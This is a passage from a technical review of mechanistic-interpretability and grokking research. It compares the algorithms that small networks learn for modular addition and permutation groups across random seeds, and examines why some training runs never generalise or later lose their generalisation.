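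In the shorter *Unifying* paper, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues conclude that both architectures contain both patterns, with Pizza-like neurons in the first layer and Clock-like interactions in later layers and the logits. This fits an odd result from Yip and colleagues, whose constant-attention network followed the Pizza's steps but produced logits that matched the Clock's formula better than the Pizza's. On this reading, "Pizza" mostly describes how a network combines its inputs, "Clock" describes the output it approaches, and Zhong and colleagues' measures show how close it gets.

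That seems to be the best account of the learned-attention networks examined in detail so far, but some differences remain. Side-by-side networks keep the inputs apart, and Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues group them with the rest only by treating the disc as a flattened torus. But flattening loses information, which causes the Pizza's weak spots. Not all other researchers have accepted that the two are one algorithm. Sager and colleagues, for example, cite Zhong and colleagues for the finding that architecture, training settings or seed can change the algorithm, and tested their own networks for signs of the Pizza.

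### What independently trained networks share

So far the evidence for a common algorithm has come from researchers who looked for waves. Schiffman used a method that does not assume waves. At a chosen layer, it finds the directions along which the activity varies strongly and to which the output is sensitive. Schiffman calls these directions a core, and tests whether they are sufficient for the task and whether removing them ruins performance.

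Schiffman trained three two-layer transformers from different seeds on addition modulo 53, using half of the pairs. At around epoch 800, when test accuracy jumped, each network formed a core that passed both checks. Schiffman then fitted a linear map to what happens inside the core when one adds 1. After grokking, the map in all three networks consisted of rotations that neither shrank nor grew, but the rotation frequencies differed between networks.

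This supports the idea of a common method, since rotations emerged without anyone building them into the analysis. But it can't settle whether Clock and Pizza are two algorithms, because both would produce roughly the same rotation by the end of the network.

The number of rotations also changed with training time. When Schiffman continued training to 20,000 epochs with weight decay on, the cores grew from about 15 dimensions to 50, and the number of frequencies approached 26. That is the maximum for a modulus of 53, whose natural logarithm is only about 4. The number of dimensions sufficient for the task hardly changed, so the extra ones were redundant copies. When Schiffman switched weight decay off after grokking, the cores stayed compact. A logarithmic number of frequencies may therefore reflect a stage of training rather than a fixed feature of the algorithm.

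Ding and colleagues had found the opposite: stronger weight decay leaves fewer frequencies. Schiffman's explanation for the increase is that the penalty for a wave grows with the square of its height, so many small waves have a lower total penalty than a few tall ones. But how the penalty grows depends on how the waves share the weights. In the rough estimate given earlier for a network with an embedding and one layer of neurons, the penalty grows more slowly than the height, so a few tall waves have the lower total. The two studies differ in architecture and other settings, and it is not yet clear which difference reverses the effect.

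The three transformers that Schiffman trained to predict a random sequence give a cleaner match because the true process is known. The sequence has four symbols, and at each step it keeps the current symbol with probability 0.75 or moves to the next one. The three networks' cores lay almost at right angles to one another, so a direction in one network corresponded to little in another. Yet the maps that Schiffman fitted inside them had the eigenvalues of the true process, 0.75 ± 0.25i and 0.50, to within about 0.02. The correlation of about 0.99 between these cores is weaker evidence than it seems, because two of the three correlations behind it are also fairly high for random directions, at 0.89 and 0.65. The third distinguishes cores from random directions better, at 0.95 versus 0.16.

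### The same formula, but different logits

Sager and colleagues found the same Fourier computation modulo 31 under all 13 learning rules that led to grokking. They also measured how closely the networks agree. In networks trained with the standard rule, keeping only the six strongest of the 15 input frequencies gave 86% test accuracy, while keeping six random ones gave 40%. Removing the six strongest reduced accuracy to 19%.

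None of these networks learned the Pizza algorithm. Their distance irrelevance was above 0.97 for every seed and rule; it is low when the right answer's logit depends strongly on the difference between the inputs. Adding the Pizza's formula to the Clock's explained at most 0.12 percentage points more of the variation in the logits, compared with 19 points more for an artificial Pizza. But the architecture probably explains this result better than the learning rules do, because these networks, like side-by-side networks, give each input its own weights.

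The networks agree less in their logits than in their predictions. For two seeds trained with the standard rule on the same data, the correlation between all the logits was 0.446. Across learning rules it was between 0.427 and 0.467, so changing the rule made the logits differ about as much as changing the seed did.

The low correlation does not mean the seeds use different formulas. Waves in a + b − c, the form the Fourier algorithm predicts, explained 57% of the variance in a network's logits, and the unexplained parts of two seeds correlated at 0.235. The unexplained 43% therefore contributes about 0.10 to the total correlation, which leaves about 0.35 for the waves. Dividing that by the waves' 57% share gives a correlation of about 0.6 between the two networks' waves. Two networks with identical waves would correlate at only 0.67 if their unexplained parts differed this much.

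Most of the disagreement thus comes from variation that the algorithm does not describe. This variation rarely affects which answer a network gives, and the fitted waves alone classified every unseen pair correctly. But calling this "the same algorithm" leaves a large part of each network's output unexplained. The 57% explained here is far below the 95% that Nanda and colleagues' formula explained in their main network, and Sager and colleagues found little sign of a second computation that the seeds share.

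### How many algorithms are there?

Whether Clock and Pizza are one algorithm or two depends on how much detail two networks must share to count as the same. Sun and Toneva compare "interpretations", descriptions of a network at a chosen level of detail, instead of speaking of a network's algorithm, because they found that defining sameness without choosing a level gives absurd results. The evidence on modular addition supports a different count at each level.

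| What two networks must share | How many algorithms |
|---|---|
| Adding waves of several frequencies until the right answer leads | One |
| The shape that the first neurons receive | Two extremes, disc and torus, with networks in between |
| How strongly the right answer's lead depends on the difference between the inputs | No whole number, since networks cover a continuous range |
| The set of frequencies, ignoring relabelling | 68,211 for sets of five modulo 113 |
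| The particular neurons and weights | Practically one for each run |

The conclusion that there is one algorithm applies only to networks that researchers have managed to explain. Zhong and colleagues left out most of their networks because the embeddings did not form clean circles, and some of those networks might add in another way.

The first level is enough for predicting answers to new sums, because all the networks that have fully learned the task give the same answers. The lower levels matter when someone changes the network afterwards. Sager and colleagues retrained two kinds of addition network on subtraction. Networks that used about 154 of their 256 first-layer neurons learned it in 640 epochs on average. Those that used nearly all of them took 1,540, slightly longer than the 1,410 epochs needed from scratch. Much of the difference came from the nearly unused neurons. Removing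 them before retraining did not affect addition, but the faster networks then took 1,204 epochs to learn subtraction instead of 652.

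## Do seeds also differ on tasks beyond modular addition?

Seeds also lead to different solutions on a task that involves shuffling a set of objects. A network can solve this task with components of different sizes, and the seed affects which components it learns. This is a harder test than modular addition, where the seed affects which frequencies a network uses, but relabelling the numbers turns any frequency into any other. No relabelling can exchange components of different sizes.

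### Addition as a special case

Five objects can be rearranged in 120 ways, called permutations, and the set of all 120 is S5. Doing one permutation after another always gives another of the 120. S5 is a group, which is a set with a rule for combining any two elements into an element of the set. In a group, one element changes nothing, every element has an inverse that undoes it, and the bracketing of a longer combination doesn't matter. The numbers 0 to 112 also form a group under addition modulo 113. That group is particularly simple because every number is a repeated sum of 1 and a + b equals b + a. In S5 the order matters. For example, swapping places 1 and 2 and then places 2 and 3 gives a different result from doing the swaps in the reverse order.

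A representation assigns a matrix to each element so that multiplying two matrices corresponds to combining their elements. Adding modulo 113 works like adding rotations, so each frequency k gives a representation that assigns each number r the 2 × 2 matrix rotating the plane by 2πkr/113. Larger representations often split into smaller ones. Those that don't split are called irreducible, and from here on "representation" means an irreducible one.

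S5 has six representations besides the trivial one, which assigns 1 to every permutation. The smallest is the sign, which assigns 1 to permutations made of an even number of swaps and −1 to the rest. The standard representation assigns each permutation a 4 × 4 matrix that rearranges five equally spaced points on a sphere in four-dimensional space. The same idea is easier to picture in three dimensions, where every permutation of a tetrahedron's four corners is a rotation or reflection of the tetrahedron.

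Chughtai and colleagues proposed one algorithm for all finite groups. The network looks up matrices for a and b, multiplies them to get the matrix for the combination ab, and multiplies that by the matrix that undoes a candidate answer c. The score for c is the trace (the sum of the diagonal entries) of the resulting matrix. If c is correct, this is the identity matrix, which has the largest possible trace. For modular addition the trace is 2cos(w(a + b − c)), so the method reduces to the Clock's formula.

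For the standard representation, the trace is the number of objects that ab and c put in the same place, minus one. The right answer agrees on all five objects and scores 4. The best wrong answers agree on three and score 2, and each differs from the right answer by a single swap. The sign representation gives these wrong answers −1 and the right answer 1. Adding the two scores raises the right answer's lead from 2 to 3, because the best wrong answers are now those that agree on two objects, with a total of 2. A second frequency has a similar effect in modular addition.

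### Fifty seeds on S5

Chughtai and colleagues trained a network without attention. It had a separate embedding for each of the two permutations and a layer of 128 neurons. They trained it on 40% of the 14,400 possible pairs and used every training pair at each step, so the order of examples could not vary.

Their main network learned the sign around epoch 250 and the standard representation only around epoch 50,000. By the end, 7 neurons were used for the sign, 119 were used for the standard representation, and 2 were never active. The two traces explained 84.8% of the variance in the logits, and keeping only that part of the logits lowered the test loss by 70%. Removing the standard representation of ab from the neurons' output raised the loss from 2.4 × 10⁻⁶ to 7.55, far worse than guessing, while removing the sign raised it to only 0.0009.

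They then repeated the training with 50 seeds. Networks most often learned two key representations, usually the sign and the standard one, but some learned different ones or more than two. The scores in the table are traces for a single representation, and the sign-standard representation is the standard matrix multiplied by the sign.

| Representation | Matrix size | Right answer's score | Best wrong answer's score | Frequency over 50 seeds |
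|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sign | 1 × 1 | 1 | 1 | Among the two most common |
| Standard | 4 × 4 | 4 | 2 | Among the two most common |
| Sign-standard | 4 × 4 | 4 | 1 | Less common |
| Two of dimension five | 5 × 5 | 5 | 1 | Each about as common as sign-standard |
| Dimension six | 6 × 6 | 6 | 1 | Never |

These differences are more fundamental than differences in frequency. In S5, the only relabellings that preserve the full table of combinations are those that rename the five objects. Renaming doesn't change how many objects a permutation leaves in place or whether it is even or odd. It leaves every trace unchanged, so it turns each representation into a version of itself. A network that relies on the standard representation therefore cannot be a relabelled copy of one that relies on the sign-standard, even though their matrices are the same size. Representations of different dimensions differ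 even more, because their matrices are different sizes.

Chughtai and colleagues also trained networks with and without attention on seven groups, using four seeds for each. All the networks fitted the proposed algorithm, but they differed in which representations they learned and how many. Transformers consistently learned fewer representations than the networks without attention, despite having more parameters. Chughtai and colleagues take this as evidence for weak universality, in which networks share a family of solutions, but against strong universality.

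The number of representations each network uses is less certain than which ones dominate. Chughtai and colleagues count a representation as key if its trace correlates with the logits at above 0.005, a very low threshold. By comparison, the two correlations in the main network were 0.509 and 0.767, so some of the extra representations in other runs may contribute very little.

### Do the networks multiply matrices?

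In *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment with 128 networks on S5 and 100 on S6, the permutations of six objects. They concluded that the neurons sort permutations into cosets, and that the networks don't multiply matrices except in the trivial case of the sign.

Suppose shuffle a moves the object in place 1 to place m, and shuffle b moves the object in place n to place 5. If we apply a and then b, the object that starts in place 1 ends up in place 5 exactly when m = n. A neuron can check this by giving the five places the values 4, 2, 0, −2 and −4, then adding the value of m and subtracting the value of n. The total is zero when m = n and non-zero otherwise. The 24 permutations that send place 1 to a given place form a coset, so the neuron's output depends only on which coset each input belongs to. The results of all 25 such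 checks, one for each pair of starting and final places, identify the permutation.

In the vast majority of neurons, the input from each permutation hardly varied within the cosets of some subgroup, a smaller group inside S5. When Stander and colleagues removed the neurons without this pattern, accuracy stayed the same in 126 of the 128 S5 networks and fell to 99% and 98% in the other two. They also showed that the match between logits and traces doesn't favour matrix multiplication, because a network that counts how many cosets ab and c share would produce the same match. For the cosets in the example, this count is the number of objects that ab and c put in the same place, which is the standard trace plus one.

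Stander and colleagues replaced each neuron's output with the absolute value of its input. Accuracy stayed perfect, and the average loss fell from 2.0 × 10⁻⁶ to 3.7 × 10⁻¹³. They consider this result especially hard to explain with matrices, but a large fall is likely under either account. As in the Pizza networks, the original output already contains half the absolute value, and only that part combines information from both permutations. The replacement should therefore roughly double the right answer's lead. Doubling the lead roughly squares a small loss, which alone would bring it to about 4 × 10⁻¹².

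In *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) found that both groups had described the same neurons incompletely. In the 100 S5 networks they trained, each neuron's weights belonged to a single representation and were also constant on cosets. When both are true, the values a neuron gives to the five places are the heights of the five points on the four-dimensional sphere, measured along some fixed direction. The coset account allows each neuron to use any suitable values, whereas in Wu and colleagues' account, the 25 neurons in a circuit all use the same direction.

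The circuit is easy to understand when the heights are shared. Each neuron corresponds to one starting place and one final place, and when it is active it lowers the score of every answer that makes that move. Any candidate answer makes five moves, so five neurons can lower its score. The inputs to these five neurons always add up to zero, because each of the five heights is added once and subtracted once. For the right answer, every input is zero. If the heights are all different, a wrong answer must produce some nonzero inputs, so at least one is positive and that neuron lowers the answer's score. Chughtai and colleagues could reconstruct the entries of the product matrix almost exactly from the neurons' combined activity, but no single neuron has to hold one of those entries.

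Wu and colleagues tested their account by using it to prove minimum accuracies for individual networks. For each network, a program builds an idealised version that follows the account exactly and calculates how far the right answer's logit is ahead of the next highest. It then calculates how much the real network's logits could differ from the ideal ones. The real network must be right wherever the lead is larger than the possible difference. This method guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45% of the networks, but gave no guarantee for about half. It took 0.75 seconds on average, compared with 2.20 seconds for testing every pair. The coset account alone gave no guarantee for any network.

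Wu and colleagues point out that a failed proof is only weak evidence against an explanation, because the calculation may be too cautious. But many of the networks without a guarantee did depart from the description. In some, the direction differed between neurons of the same circuit, and these networks had higher loss and larger weights. Others lacked some of the required neurons. The seed therefore seems to affect how regular a circuit becomes as well as which representations it uses, even though the networks were almost perfectly accurate.

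In an informal test posted online, a mathematician new to the field tried to distinguish between the two accounts using two groups with 104 elements each. One is the dihedral group of rotations and reflections of a regular 52-sided polygon, and the other is a dicyclic group. Their representations have identical traces, but the dihedral group has 53 two-element subgroups and the dicyclic group has one. Among the 105 seeds where the networks generalised on both groups, a simple classifier identified the answer's coset no more accurately from the network's activity than from the representations the network already used.

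This counts little against the coset account, because the test covered only normal subgroups, those whose left and right cosets coincide, and most of the circuits that Stander and colleagues describe use subgroups that aren't normal. If Wu and colleagues are right that cosets and representations describe the same neurons, neither should add much to the other. The groups differed most clearly in training, in a way that neither account predicts. Networks trained on the dihedral group generalised for 129 of 138 seeds, after about 22,000 epochs on average, while those trained on the dicyclic group generalised for 112, after about 40,000.

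### Why are some representations more common?

Relabelling can't exchange the representations of S5, so symmetry doesn't require them to be equally likely. It is still puzzling that fewer networks learn the sign-standard representation than the standard one, since the sign-standard representation better separates the right answer from the wrong ones.

Wu and colleagues explain this by the number of neurons each circuit needs. A circuit for the standard representation needs one neuron for each pair of its five points, or 25 in total. Under the sign-standard representation, odd permutations also send every point to the opposite side of the sphere, so the circuit must include the five opposite points too, which brings the total to 100 neurons. Across all the representations of S5, how often networks learn a representation correlates with the number of points it needs, not with its dimension.

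Chughtai and colleagues varied the width from 32 to 256 neurons and saw no noticeable effect on which representations the networks learned. This suggests that the number of neurons isn't the main constraint, because if it were, wider networks should learn the sign-standard representation more often. Training might still find a smaller circuit more easily even when there is room for a larger one, but Wu and colleagues did not test this.

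Theory suggests that the initial weights also matter. He, Wang and colleagues (2026) extend the earlier analysis of modular addition to all finite groups in *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition*. They prove that each neuron almost always settles on one representation when neurons square their input, initial outputs are very small, and the network trains on the complete table. The neuron's weights then depend on each of the representation's matrices only through one pair of directions, the same form that Wu and colleagues found.

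In He and colleagues' experiments on the permutations of four objects, neurons settled on larger representations more often. They attribute this to the random initial weights, which tend to contain more of the larger representations. A representation of dimension d accounts for d² of the independent directions in a list of weights, so in S5 random weights have on average 36/120 of their squared size in the six-dimensional representation and only 1/120 in the sign representation. This fits Chughtai and colleagues' main network, where standard neurons far outnumbered sign neurons, but it doesn't fit the complete absence of the six-dimensional representation from their 50 runs. Chughtai and colleagues' networks had weight decay and trainable embeddings, which He and colleagues' did not. On modular addition, networks with those features keep only a few frequencies, so similar pruning could remove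 the larger representations in S5.

Marchetti, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *Sequential Group Composition*, predict the opposite preference for the order of learning. They studied networks that combine a sequence of k elements, starting from vanishingly small weights. With one-hot inputs, the benefit of aligning a neuron with a real representation of dimension d is proportional to

1 / d^((k − 1)/2)

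so smaller representations should come first. With two inputs, a four-dimensional representation offers half the benefit of the sign, and with five inputs it offers a sixteenth. Marchetti and colleagues describe this order as a form of strong universality, and suggest that it was hard to see in earlier experiments because the effect is weak for two inputs. Chughtai and colleagues did find that networks consistently learned the sign first, though the rest didn't follow a strict order of size. But in this theory, a sufficiently wide network eventually learns every representation. It might explain a common order of learning without explaining why different seeds keep different representations.

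### Longer sequences and brackets

Larger networks can also learn different methods for the same task. Li, Guo and Andreas (2025), in *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, trained language models to follow sequences of 100 permutations of three or five objects and give the arrangement after each one. Nearly all the runs fell into two groups.

In the associative method, each layer combines neighbouring stretches of the sequence, doubling the length each one covers, so seven layers are enough for 100 steps. In the parity-associative method, the model first works out whether the combined permutation is even or odd (the sign representation again), which it can do for the whole sequence in a few layers. It then finds the rest of the answer by combining stretches.

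To tell the methods apart, Li and colleagues changed the first permutation in a sequence, restored parts of the model's original internal activity, and checked when the original answer returned. They also trained simple classifiers to read the arrangement and its parity from each layer. The two tests always placed a given model in the same group. Li and colleagues caution that a model using either method must show that method's patterns, but showing them doesn't prove that the model follows the method exactly.

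Some of these models had the same settings and initial weights and differed only in the order of their training examples, which makes them cleaner evidence for the effect of chance than Zhong and colleagues had for Clock and Pizza. Architecture and earlier training still affected how likely a model was to learn each method. GPT-2 models split roughly evenly between the two. Pythia models usually learned the associative method if they had already been trained on text and the parity-associative method if they had not. Training first on parity alone reliably produced the parity-associative method, even in Pythia models that would otherwise have learned the associative one. Models using either method could be almost perfect on sequences up to about the training length, though those using the associative method generally stayed accurate at greater lengths.

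Outside group theory, the evidence is thinner. In *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (2026), small transformers learned to process nested brackets, which requires matching each closing bracket to an opening one that may be far back. The same circuit appeared in several variants of the task, each with its own initial weights. One additional seed produced a different circuit, in which the first attention layer specialised instead of the second. A single run can't show how often this happens, and moving a computation to another layer may not change the algorithm. The two circuits also matched distant brackets with similar accuracy, unlike the networks in *Patterning* (2026), where the training data fit two bracket rules that disagree on new sequences.

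## Why do some runs never generalise?

In some runs, the network fits its training examples but still gets most other questions wrong when training stops. Researchers have found two things that can prevent it from generalising. With a small training set, memorising the examples can be more efficient than learning the general rule, and without weight decay, rounding errors can stop learning. Many other failed runs may have needed more training time.

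### When memorising is cheaper

*Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (Varma, Shah and colleagues, 2023) treats a network as a mixture of two circuits, one that memorises the training examples and one that computes the rule. Both answer the training questions correctly, but they can differ in efficiency, meaning how large their logits are for a given size of weights. Larger logits lower the loss even after every training answer is right, but they usually require larger weights, and weight decay pushes the weights back down. Where these two pressures balance, the more efficient circuit should be the stronger one.

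Grokking is delayed only if the generalising circuit also develops more slowly than the memorising one. Varma and colleagues illustrated this with a simulation of two lookup tables, one memorising and one generalising, whose strengths could change during training. When the generalising table was more efficient but slower to strengthen, the test loss fell late. The loss fell at once when both tables strengthened equally fast, and it never fell when the generalising table was less efficient.

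The size of the training set determines which circuit is more efficient. A circuit that computes the rule needs no change when the set grows from 3,830 pairs to 3,831, but a memorising circuit has to store the extra pair, which takes larger weights. Memorising is therefore more efficient for very small sets, and computing the rule is more efficient for large ones. Varma and colleagues call the crossover point the critical dataset size.

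The simulation also suggests what happens near this point. Let P_G and P_M be the sizes of the weights with which the generalising and memorising circuits produce logits of height 1. Varma and colleagues assume that logits of height h need weights of size h^(1/κ) times as large, where κ is roughly the number of layers. Weight decay penalises the square of this size. If the circuits use separate weights and have heights g and m, the total penalty is proportional to

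α(g^(2/κ) P_G² + m^(2/κ) P_M²)

where α is the strength of weight decay. Changing α multiplies both terms equally, so it doesn't affect which circuit is cheaper. The theory therefore predicts that the critical size is the same for any strength of weight decay, provided there is some.

At the critical size, P_G and P_M are equal. If κ is less than 2, splitting the height between the circuits gives a lower weight-decay penalty than using only one, so the network should end up with a mixture. If κ is greater than 2, any mixture has a higher penalty than either circuit alone. Training could then settle on either one, and the initial weights might determine which. (For the same reason, a few tall waves had a lower penalty than many small ones in the earlier estimate for networks with embeddings.) Varma and colleagues observed a mixture, which they call semi-grokking, in a network near the critical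 size that improved late in training but reached only 83% test accuracy.

Their strongest evidence is an effect they call ungrokking. They continued training a network that had already grokked, this time on a set much smaller than the critical size, and its test accuracy fell back to a low level. Lack of training time can't explain this, because the network had already learned the rule and further training replaced it with memorised answers.

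### When rounding stops the learning

Nanda and colleagues' networks needed weight decay or a similar restraint to grok. The efficiency theory suggests that one reason may be that training without such a restraint doesn't explicitly penalise inefficient circuits. In *Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability*, Prieto, Barsbey and colleagues (2025) found another reason in the way computers calculate the loss.

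The usual loss depends on the softmax, which turns logits into probabilities by raising e to the power of each logit and dividing each result by the sum of them all. Standard 32-bit numbers have only about seven significant digits, so adding 0.00000004 to 1 gives exactly 1. If a wrong answer's logit is 17 below the right answer's, its term in the sum is about 0.00000004 times the right answer's, and can be lost to rounding. If all the wrong answers' terms are lost, the computer gives the right answer a probability of exactly 1 and a loss of exactly 0. The gradient for the right answer's logit is this probability minus 1, so it is also 0.

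Prieto and colleagues call this softmax collapse. The wrong answers' logits can still receive small gradients, but these are not enough for the model to generalise. When they deliberately set only the right answer's gradient to zero, generalisation stopped in much the same way.

Logits become this large because a network that has fitted the training set can lower its loss by scaling them all up by the same factor. This makes the right answers more probable without changing any prediction. Prieto and colleagues found that once the network had fitted the training set, the gradients pointed largely in the direction that scales up the logits. Weight decay limits this growth, which may be one reason it helps.

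They tested the explanation on addition modulo 113, using networks with two layers of 200 neurons and no weight decay. With larger training sets, test accuracy began to rise but stopped when the collapse began, and it rose further when the softmax used 64-bit numbers. With 40% of the pairs, the collapse came before any progress, even at the higher precision. The researchers then replaced e^x in the softmax with a function that grows much more slowly:

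s(x) = x + 1 for x ≥ 0, and 1/(1 − x) for x < 0

With this change, networks trained on 40% of the pairs grokked without weight decay, even though their weights grew substantially. In another experiment, Prieto and colleagues removed the part of each update that only rescales the logits, and the networks generalised quickly, without first overfitting.

These interventions are strong evidence that rounding caused the failures. They also show that grokking doesn't require shrinking weights, so the efficiency theory can't fully explain grokking. The theory still applies to training with weight decay, the setting Varma and colleagues developed it for.

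The way numbers are encoded also affects generalisation. Prieto and colleagues replaced each one-hot vector with a random string of 14 binary digits, which makes the pairs harder to memorise. Training and test accuracy then rose together, again without weight decay.

### How often do runs fail?

Ootani measured grok rates in a transformer with 11,856 weights, pretrained on a small amount of English text. The task was addition modulo 10, with 80 of the 100 possible pairs in the training set.

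| Weight decay | Grok rate |
|---|---|
| 0 | 20% |
| 0.01 | 27% |
| 0.1 | 90% |
| 1 | 0% |

Ootani says each rate comes from ten seeds, but ten runs can't give 27%. The 27% matches the 81 successes in 300 runs from another experiment with the same weight decay. Some weight decay clearly helps, as both explanations predict, but too much seems to prevent the network from learning at all. The best setting depends on the network, since a weight decay of 1 works well in some of the larger networks described below.

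The share of possible questions used for training had a similarly large effect. Ootani trained the same transformer to calculate ab + cd from four digits, which gives 10,000 possible questions. The table shows how many runs succeeded.

| Share of questions used for training | Modulo 7 | Modulo 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0 of 3 | not tested |
| 10% | 3 of 3 | 0 of 5 |
| 20% | 3 of 3 | 3 of 5 |
| 40% | 3 of 3 | 5 of 5 |

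When Ootani repeated the modulo 10 task with ten seeds, four runs succeeded when trained on 20% of the questions and all ten succeeded when trained on 30%. The seed therefore matters mainly in a narrow range of training set sizes, below which nearly every run fails and above which nearly every run succeeds. This is roughly what a critical dataset size would produce, although Ootani did not measure the efficiency of the circuits. The threshold was usually higher for a larger modulus, but on a three-digit task with 30% of the questions, all ten runs succeeded modulo 6 and all ten failed modulo 5.

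All of Ootani's runs start from the same weights, so the seed can affect these outcomes only through the choice and order of the training examples. Rounding, which varies with the number of processor threads, also affects them. When Ootani used four threads instead of one, 28 seeds began to succeed and 21 stopped succeeding, so the total rose only from 74 to 81 out of 300. The data are compatible with no change in the underlying success rate, or with a rise of up to about seven percentage points.

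The seed still had some influence. Only 49 of the 300 outcomes differed between the two settings, whereas about 115 would have differed if the seed had no influence and each run succeeded or failed independently at these rates. The seed's influence was weaker in the comparison between processor types, where 19 of 100 seeds changed outcome, closer to the roughly 25 expected by chance. Some changes were large, with one seed falling from 80% accuracy to zero. Others may come from a single answer, because only 20 pairs remained for testing and 14 correct answers counted as success.

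Initial weights may matter more on another task. In *Grokking vs. Learning*, Manning-Coe, Gliozzi and colleagues (2025) trained networks on the Ising model, a simple model of a magnet. Each example was a 16 × 16 grid of tiny magnets pointing up or down, and the network had to classify the grid as ordered or disordered. To produce grokking, the researchers multiplied the initial weights by a constant. At the larger multipliers, one of the ten seeds persistently failed to grok, even after 100,000 epochs. The order of the examples can't be responsible because the network saw all 300 training grids at every step. Multiplying the weights leaves their relative sizes unchanged, so this seed may have started with an unfavourable pattern of weights. We can't tell from one failure in ten how common such seeds are, since it is compatible with any rate from 0.3% to 45%. On addition modulo 113, with 70%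 of the pairs used for training, every seed reached 100% accuracy.

The largest survey of training settings is Kataria (2026), in *Quantifying the Memorization-to-Generalization Transition*. It covers 384 combinations of task, network width, training share, learning rate and weight decay, each with one seed. The networks had two hidden layers and no attention, and the tasks were addition modulo 113 and division modulo 97. In 28 runs, training became unstable and broke down. Of the other 356, 297 grokked within 150,000 steps. Nearly all did so with a weight decay of 1 or more, compared with fewer than 60% at 0.1. Among the successful runs, the time to grok roughly followed

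T ∝ H^(−0.27) D^(−2.04) η^(−0.50) λ^(−0.64)

where H is the width, D the share of pairs used for training, η the learning rate and λ the weight decay. By this formula, doubling the training share makes grokking about four times as fast, while doubling the width makes it only 1.2 times as fast.

Kataria then repeated ten of the combinations with five seeds each. The standard deviation of the grokking time was typically 8% of the mean, and Kataria gives a maximum of 18%, for a combination near the boundary between success and failure. But the paper's table includes a combination at 68%, where only four of the five runs succeeded. That combination had strong weight decay and 97% of the pairs for training, so it should have been among the most likely to succeed.

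Kataria also estimates that initialisation explains only 1–2% of the variation in the logarithm of grokking time. But the settings varied so widely that the delay before grokking ranged from 100 steps to over 100,000, and almost any effect of the seed would look small beside that. The seed could still have a large effect when the settings are fixed. The estimate also excludes runs that never generalise, because they have no grokking time.

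### Never, or not yet?

Seeds can differ much more in other set-ups. In *Spectral Entropy Collapse as a Phase Transition in Delayed Generalisation*, Truong, Truong and colleagues (2026) trained a one-layer transformer on 20% of the pairs modulo 97. Five seeds with the same settings grokked after 9,200, 11,300, 12,000, 12,300 and 26,500 steps. The grok rate would have been 20% with a budget of 10,000 steps, 80% with 15,000 and 100% with 30,000.

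Many runs reported as failures might therefore have generalised with more training. In another experiment, Truong and colleagues disturbed the network's internal activity to delay grokking, and 28 of 30 runs generalised within 50,000 steps. The other two fitted their training data normally and might have generalised later. Power and colleagues' best-known run took close to a million steps.

Some of Kataria's failed runs may also have just needed more than 150,000 steps. According to the fitted formula, reducing weight decay from 1 to 0.1 makes grokking take 4.4 times as long. Kataria conjectures that longer training would not help below a weight decay of about 1, which conflicts with Varma and colleagues' prediction that the strength of weight decay affects the timing of grokking but not the critical dataset size.

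A failure that lasts much longer can still depend on the training method. In *Post-Grokking Collapse at the Representation–Readout Interface in Muon-Trained Transformers*, Janati, El Maghraoui and Belfatmi (2026) trained a four-layer transformer on modular addition. With AdamW, it had not grokked after 300,000 steps, but with Muon, a newer method, the same architecture grokked after 52,600. Truong and colleagues report that a network without attention still failed on addition modulo 41 after 80,000 steps. Their settings are a more likely cause than the one they suggest, which is that such networks lack a built-in tendency towards wave-like solutions. Kataria's networks and Manning-Coe and colleagues' networks also had no attention, yet most of Kataria's succeeded, as did all of Manning-Coe and colleagues' on modular addition.

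Repeating a failed run with new seeds gives some information, but a few repeats leave the true grok rate uncertain. If all ten runs fail, the usual 95% confidence interval for the rate extends from zero to 30.8%, because a true rate of 30.8% would still produce ten failures 2.5% of the time. Bringing the upper limit below 5% would take 72 failures in a row, and below 1% about 370. Even then, the result would apply only to that network, with those settings and that budget.

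In Ootani's experiments, a small network learned ab + cd modulo 10 almost perfectly with 40% of the questions in the training set. All ten runs failed with 8%, even though the network was big enough to learn the task.

Ten successes in ten runs still leave the true success rate uncertain. In one set of ten runs on addition modulo 10 with a weight decay of 0.1, all ten succeeded, while Ootani's table gives a success rate of 90% and a larger experiment had 86 successes in 100. These results are consistent, because if the true rate were 86%, all ten runs would succeed about 22% of the time.

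Small samples are more useful for comparing two conditions that differ sharply. If all ten runs fail in one condition and all ten succeed in another, the probability of a split that extreme is about 1 in 90,000 if the two success rates are equal. If one condition has no successes in ten runs and the other has four, the comparison is inconclusive, because equal rates would produce a difference at least that large about 9% of the time.

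No number of failed runs can show that a network would never generalise, because it might have done so with longer training. Showing that requires evidence about what keeps the network from improving. Ungrokking is some evidence for very small training sets, since training on one moves even a network that has already generalised back to memorising. When there is no weight decay, softmax collapse also offers some evidence, because it removes much of the gradient.

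### Networks that generalise and then lose it

A network that has grokked can fail later, even if its training set doesn't change. Janati and colleagues continued training one-layer transformers on addition modulo 113 after they had grokked. In one run with Muon, accuracy fell within ten steps from 100% to 19% on unseen pairs, and it fell to 21% on the training pairs. Within another 300 steps, accuracy on unseen pairs was back to 99.9%. Networks trained with AdamW were more stable, but accuracy fell below 95% at one or two of the regular checks for four of five seeds, with a low of 28%. Someone who saved the network at one of those moments would have wrongly concluded that the run had failed.

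To locate the damage, Janati and colleagues compared each network just before and just after the step that broke it. They combined the internal activity from one version with the final layer from the other. The old final layer still worked on the new activity, but the new final layer failed on the old activity. The step had added nearly the same offset to the logits for every question, which favoured some answers regardless of the input. A newly fitted final layer recovered at least 98% accuracy on unseen pairs, so the internal activity still contained most of the information needed to answer correctly.

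Rounding errors were again an important cause. When the loss is almost zero, the standard calculation can produce gradients that contain a small error shared by all the answers. Janati and colleagues continued training five networks from the same saved states, once with the standard calculation and once with a more accurate one. By step 100,000, all five had collapsed with the standard calculation and none with the accurate one. But rounding can't account for every collapse. In a version of the transformer that rescales its internal activity to a fixed size, all four new seeds collapsed after grokking even with the more accurate calculation, this time because of changes to the embeddings.

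Some networks generalise and then slowly lose test accuracy while still fitting their training data. Prakash and Martin (2026) call this anti-grokking in *Detecting Overfitting in Neural Networks During Long-Horizon Grokking Using Random Matrix Theory*. In a one-layer transformer trained on modular addition, average test accuracy fell from 97% after grokking to 68% later in training, while training accuracy stayed at 100%. They found the same pattern in networks that learned to recognise handwritten digits from 1,000 images. One of those networks had only 50% test accuracy after ten million steps without weight decay. A small amount of weight decay reduced the decline but did not prevent it.

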